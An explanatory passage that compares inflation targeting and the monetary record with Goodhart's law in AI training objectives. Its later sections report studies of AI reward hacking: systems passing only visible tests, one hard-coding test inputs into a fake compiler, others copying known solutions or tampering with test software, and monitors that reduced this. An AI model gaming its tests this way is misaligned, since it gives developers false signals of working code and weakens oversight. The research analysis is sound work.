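Judged by inflation alone, the record before the pandemic looks excellent. King puts average inflation in the main Western economies close to 2 per cent from the early 1990s to 2020. By some counts more than 50 countries now have targets, and Borio observes that no country has abandoned its target after adopting one. But inflation was already falling when the first targets appeared, and the United States had brought it down without a target.

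Ball and Sheridan (2005), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, therefore compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell in both groups, and it fell further among the adopters. The adopters had also started with higher inflation. A country with unusually high inflation in one period tends to have less extreme inflation in the next under any policy, because some of the bad luck behind it does not recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To allow for it, Ball and Sheridan estimated an equation of this form:

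change in inflation = a + b × D + c × initial inflation + error

Here D is 1 for a country that adopted a target and 0 for one that did not. The coefficient b measures the effect of a target among countries that started with the same inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation fell from 6 to 2 per cent among adopters and from 4 to 2 per cent elsewhere. In a simple comparison, targets appear to have lowered inflation by an extra 2 points. But if inflation also fell to 2 per cent in the non-adopting countries that had started at 6, b is zero. With this correction, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targets had improved the behaviour of inflation, output or interest rates.

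Twenty countries is a small sample, and the two groups differed less than their labels suggest. Kiley and Mishkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Inflation Targeting from the 1990s to 2020s*, point out that the American and euro-area central banks informally followed much of the same approach, with implicit targets of around 2 per cent. Because many of the countries without formal targets were also aiming at inflation, the comparison mainly tests the value of formally announcing a target. It is much weaker evidence on whether a central bank should aim at inflation or at money.

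Later researchers matched each adopter with countries that had seemed about equally likely to adopt a target. Using this method, Lin and Ye found no significant effect on inflation in seven rich countries in 2007, but in 2009 they found large reductions in thirteen developing ones. Ardakani, Kishor and Song (2018), in *Re-evaluating the effectiveness of inflation targeting*, used a more flexible way of estimating the likelihood of adoption. They found no significant difference in the level or volatility of inflation, but in rich countries they found that targets reduced the output lost for each point that inflation fell and made interest rates steadier.

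### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

After three decades of near success, central banks missed their targets by a wide margin. King's figures for inflation, and for the fastest growth of broad money during the pandemic, are:

| | Peak inflation | Fastest broad money growth |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.1% (October 2022) | over 15% |
| Euro area | 10.6% (October 2022) | almost 13% |
| United States | 9.1% (June 2022) | over 26% |

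MPA's *Bank of Canada to hold inflation target at 2% in 2026* reports that inflation in Canada reached 8.1 per cent after staying around 2 per cent for 25 years.

King thinks the jump in food and energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 explains only part of the high inflation. In early 2024, after interest rates had risen by about 5 percentage points, inflation excluding food and energy was still around 4 per cent or more in Britain and the United States. He blames models in which people's expectations, and therefore inflation, always return to the target, as if announcing the target were enough. Officials who relied on such models saw high inflation as temporary and raised rates too late.

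King also criticises central banks for ignoring money. They had good reason to stop targeting it, but they also stopped watching it, and so lost an indicator that might have warned them. He doesn't want them to react automatically to money growth, only to ask what lies behind growth of 15 or 25 per cent. But the warning would probably have been limited. In his figures, money grew fastest in the United States, which had the lowest peak inflation of the three economies. Europe's greater exposure to the energy shock may explain that, but a forecaster relying on money alone would have ranked the three wrongly.

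Other economists judge the same episode more favorably. Kiley and Mishkin conclude that central banks with inflation targets have, on balance, managed both the financial crisis and the pandemic well. Mishkin was an early advocate of inflation targeting and co-wrote the 1999 book that defined it. Borio agrees that the regime coped with the surge but criticizes it over financial stability. White grants that the Bank of Canada has learned from the episode but wants a different framework because of the debt left by decades of low interest rates.

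### Where things stand in late 2026

Inflation is above target again after a war in the Middle East raised energy prices. In the euro area it rose from 2.1 per cent in October 2025 to 4.0 per cent a year later, according to Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026), and energy accounted for 1.89 points of that. The first estimate for November is 3.7 per cent, or 2.4 per cent without energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, as Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) reports. An economist at the bank ING told Xinhua that firms were still absorbing most of the extra energy cost in their profit margins, but might yet pass it on.

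British inflation was 3.6 per cent in October, and 2.8 per cent on the same narrower measure, according to Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026). Energy explains less of the American overshoot. Warsh said in October that inflation had exceeded the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent goal for close to six years, which by the bank's own standard is a failure of control.

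Despite this, the major central banks have kept their targets. The European Central Bank kept its 2 per cent target in a review that ended in June 2025. That August the Federal Reserve also kept its 2 per cent goal, but dropped its 2020 policy of letting inflation run above 2 per cent to make up for earlier shortfalls. The Fed will devote one of its 2027 meetings entirely to strategy.

Canada has renewed its inflation target of 2 per cent, the midpoint of a range from 1 to 3 per cent, for January 2027 to December 2031. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* says that research for the review covered supply shocks, housing and the measurement of underlying inflation. One staff study found that higher interest rates lower house prices substantially but affect the supply of homes only slowly and modestly. A central bank can therefore restrain the housing part of the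 price index without doing much about the housing shortage behind it.

White had asked for a fundamental review that began with the dangers of debt. But in February 2025 the governor, Tiff Macklem, had ruled out reconsidering the 2 per cent target, the first time since 1995 that the bank had closed that question in advance (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The renewal therefore shows that the Canadian authorities still trust the target, but it is weak evidence that 2 per cent inflation serves Canadians better than the alternatives.

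## Lessons for choosing the objectives of AI systems

Writers on AI quote Goodhart's law far more often than they discuss the monetary policy behind it, but Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how the money targets failed. They think AI is especially exposed to this problem because training a deep-learning system means adjusting its parameters to improve a numerical score, which makes the measure the target by definition.

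Central banks responded to the breakdown by targeting inflation itself. Thomas and Uminsky instead recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts and involving the people a system affects, because much of what matters can't be measured. They cite a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Some of its best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records showed only who had received a diagnosis, so the model was largely picking out people who saw doctors often. Several metrics would make such a mistake easier to notice. But a training algorithm optimizes a single number, so designers who train on several metrics have to combine them into a weighted total, which is a new proxy.

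Davies, who does not write mainly about AI, argues for targeting the goal itself. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he extends the argument to schools, where he thinks "teaching to the test" is really a failure to test for the outcomes one wants. Applying the argument to AI, or matching a particular monetary episode to a failure in AI, is a further inference from the monetary record.

### What a training score stands for

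Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second AI system trained on people's judgements to estimate how much people would approve of a new answer. Other scores, called outcome rewards, come from checking the result, for example by running a program's tests. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare systems, rely on similar scores.

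*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a trained system may not do what its designers want. The score used to train it may not match their intention, and even a perfect score would not guarantee the right behaviour, because data, computing power and the system itself are limited. For example, a system that learned to recognise insects from photographs with leaves in the background may fail when the background changes. A better objective solves only the first problem. Central banks face both problems, since they can choose the wrong target, as they did with the money supply, or misjudge how to reach the right one, as Genberg warned.

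### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can separate a proxy from a goal. They caution that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, so sorting the monetary failure by them takes some interpretation:

| Mechanism | Definition | Under money targets | Under an inflation target |
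|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its error | Banks chose the aggregate with the best past fit, which was partly luck | Only errors in the price index remain |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds | M3 grew by 27% in 1972/73, far faster than in the 1960s | The bank no longer relies on money growth matching inflation |
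| Causal | The policymaker's own action changes the relationship | The 1971 reform let banks compete for deposits | Policy can still change how interest rates affect inflation |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the proxy | Banks moved business out of £M3 under the corset | Moving deposits achieves nothing, but a government can falsify the index |

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reads Goodhart's original point as a breakdown when the rules change, which fits the causal mechanism best. An inflation target does least to remove this mechanism, because the central bank still has to work through interest rates. Every inexact measure, including a price index, has some regressional error, so the target can't remove that entirely either.

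### Keeping the proxy and modelling the response

Sometimes nobody can observe the goal in time to target it. A lender, for example, has to decide on a loan before knowing whether the borrower will repay. Hennessy and Goodhart study this kind of problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). Their solution keeps the proxy but accounts for how people will respond to it.

In a simple version, a statistician uses past data, which nobody had a reason to falsify, to estimate how an outcome depends on a characteristic x. The statistician then publishes a formula:

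predicted outcome = b₀ + b × x

Future applicants want a high prediction. Raising x by an amount a adds b × a to an applicant's payoff but also subtracts (c/2) × a², so the best choice is a = b/c, which raises the prediction by b²/c. If b is 2 and c is 4, everyone adds 0.5 to x, and every prediction is 1 point too high.

Because the error is the same for everyone, the statistician can remove it by lowering b₀ by 1. If the cost of changing x depends on the percentage change instead, people with a larger x change it by more, and the statistician has to reduce the slope, here from 2 to about 1.46. In general, the statistician can work out how people would respond to each candidate formula, adjust the past data accordingly, and choose the formula that best fits the adjusted data.

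The corrected predictions are accurate, but in the example every applicant still spends 0.5 to alter x. The effort gains them nothing, yet anyone who stopped would get a prediction 1 point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart also find that cross-validation, the standard practice of testing a formula on past data held back from the estimation, does not detect the problem, because nobody had altered those data either.

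This approach answers the Lucas critique by modelling people's behaviour explicitly, but the statistician has to know how hard it is for people to alter their data. Nobody knows how hard it is for an AI system to exploit its own training score, and it probably gets easier as the system becomes more capable.

### Rewarding a checked outcome

In AI, the closest counterpart to an inflation target is a reward based on outcomes instead of on an estimate of human approval. Such estimates can become much less accurate during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI grader decided which criteria on a marking scheme each answer met. Stronger graders then checked the criteria for which the system had newly begun to earn credit. During training, the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical tasks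 and from 63 to 75 per cent on science tasks.

Checking a formal mathematical proof is close to an ideal outcome reward. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms, so it doesn't matter how the system found the proof. The main remaining risk is a badly stated theorem. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they meant. If the statement is right, a proof that passes the check achieves nearly all of the goal, although mathematicians may also want a proof that helps them understand why the theorem is true.

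Software tests are weaker, because they check a program on only a limited number of cases. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each coding system received a written specification and visible tests that covered features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might check both in one query. A reference program passed both sets, so the hidden tests were fair.

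Nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap also widened with task size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. One system produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the visible test inputs in a table.

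Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates how much reward hacking occurred. Weaker models had larger gaps, and some of them may have tried to build the complete program and failed. Either way, a developer who relies on the visible tests sees a nearly perfect score for a program that doesn't work.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a different weakness. The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models trained systems to fix faults in real software and examined how they passed the tests. About 60 per cent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 72 per cent of those in which the system had looked up the existing solution, so the reward encouraged copying. Attempts that tampered with the testing software succeeded less often, at 41 per cent. Some tests were themselves faulty and required a typing error in the output.

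The team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor to track how systems worked. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. But the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as systems improve. Unlike a central bank, which can keep the same inflation target, developers who reward systems for passing software tests have to keep revising their target.

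### Does a true goal exist?

The blogger nostalgebraist questions whether anyone can target the final goal. Kaj_Sotala (2020) quoted the argument on the forum LessWrong under the title *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*. Showing that a proxy leads to bad results requires a standard for judging them, and any standard that one can write down has Goodhart problems of its own. The commenter abramdemski says that people who think they have specified a proxy and a true goal have probably specified two proxies of different quality. For example, the price index is a proxy for inflation, which is itself a proxy for people's living standards.

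Another commenter, Brendan Long, replied that a goal can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. A charity told to reduce official COVID-19 case numbers could bribe people not to report cases, but the donor wants fewer real cases. Kaj_Sotala answered that fewer cases are only a means to something like preventing deaths or helping society, and that following this chain of goals far enough leads to one that is no longer well defined. David Manheim thinks the problem at that point is incoherent wishes rather than Goodhart's law, as with a child who has one dollar in a sweet shop and wants everything.

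In a more practical reply, the commenter Dagon argued that people can usually work out the range in which a measure is good enough. Another practical reply, from betulaster, recalled a professor's view that anyone smart enough to cheat on a good exam is smart enough to pass it honestly. Formal proofs meet that standard, since there is no easier way to satisfy the checker than to prove the theorem. The visible tests in SpecBench fell short of it because a table of stored answers could pass them.

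Each target is a proxy for some further goal, which is a good reason not to call any written objective the true goal, but some proxies are better than others. Inflation is closer to what people care about than the money supply measure M3 is, though both are proxies. In practice, the size of the gap between a proxy and what people care about matters, and so does the effect of optimisation on that gap.

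### How the gap behaves under pressure

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates one kind of gap, where the proxy leaves something out. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best result is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximises it ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a person who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one who started with 2. The omitted good always falls to its minimum, and the harm depends on how low that minimum is and how much there was to lose.

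El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a random gap instead. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them, which they assume to be independent of G. Then they ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the options with the highest M. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Under a normal distribution, extremely large gaps almost never happen, so an option with a very high score is usually good as well as lucky. Under a power law, huge gaps are rare but not negligible, and the very highest scores come mostly from them.

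They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure M stops helping the goal G, and strong when it does harm. The strong version occurs when the gap between M and G follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can then be counterproductive even if M and G have a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, their formula implies that with a correlation of 0.99 one could select roughly the best option in 50 billion before the measure lost its value.

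Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap between measure and goal is independent of the goal. When both the gap and the goal are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the correlation between measure and goal among top-scoring options fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising with the measure. They call this outcome benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. In that example, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

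These theorems assume particular distributions, and developers seldom know the distribution for a real training score. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They also think the strong version of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, but the theorems show only which conditions would produce it.

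### Where a central bank differs from a trained system

A central bank optimises weakly because it has one main, slow-acting instrument and adjusts it only a few times a year. By contrast, a training run can score a vast number of attempts, and a coding system can write any program that might pass its tests. A government with that freedom to experiment might discover it could meet an inflation target by subsidising only the goods in the price index. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests persisted as systems made more attempts, and that the worst cases often got worse.

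Central bankers also know what the target is for, so the Bank of England could explain to the public why it let inflation run above target after 2008. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training makes a system less likely to repeat a useful action that scores badly, unless the designers foresaw the case and built it into the score.

In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies recommends specifying the desired output and the available resources, and leaving the method to whoever does the work. He admits that this takes more trust than most managers have. Governments can place that trust in a central bank, whose officials have reputations to protect. In the Qwen Team's experiments, leaving the method open let AI systems copy existing solutions and interfere with the tests. Monitoring the method made the outcome reward more reliable.

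Finally, a central bank can change its methods when it misses its target. A trained system does not normally choose or revise its own reward, so the developer has to do it. In this respect the developer resembles the central bank, and the system resembles the commercial banks under the corset, which adapted to whatever rule the authorities set. The developer can correct the rule only after noticing that it has failed. Central banks get a monthly inflation figure from an independent statistics office. The nearest equivalent for a developer is a set of tests that the system never trains on, and even those become less reliable if the developer keeps using them to choose between systems.
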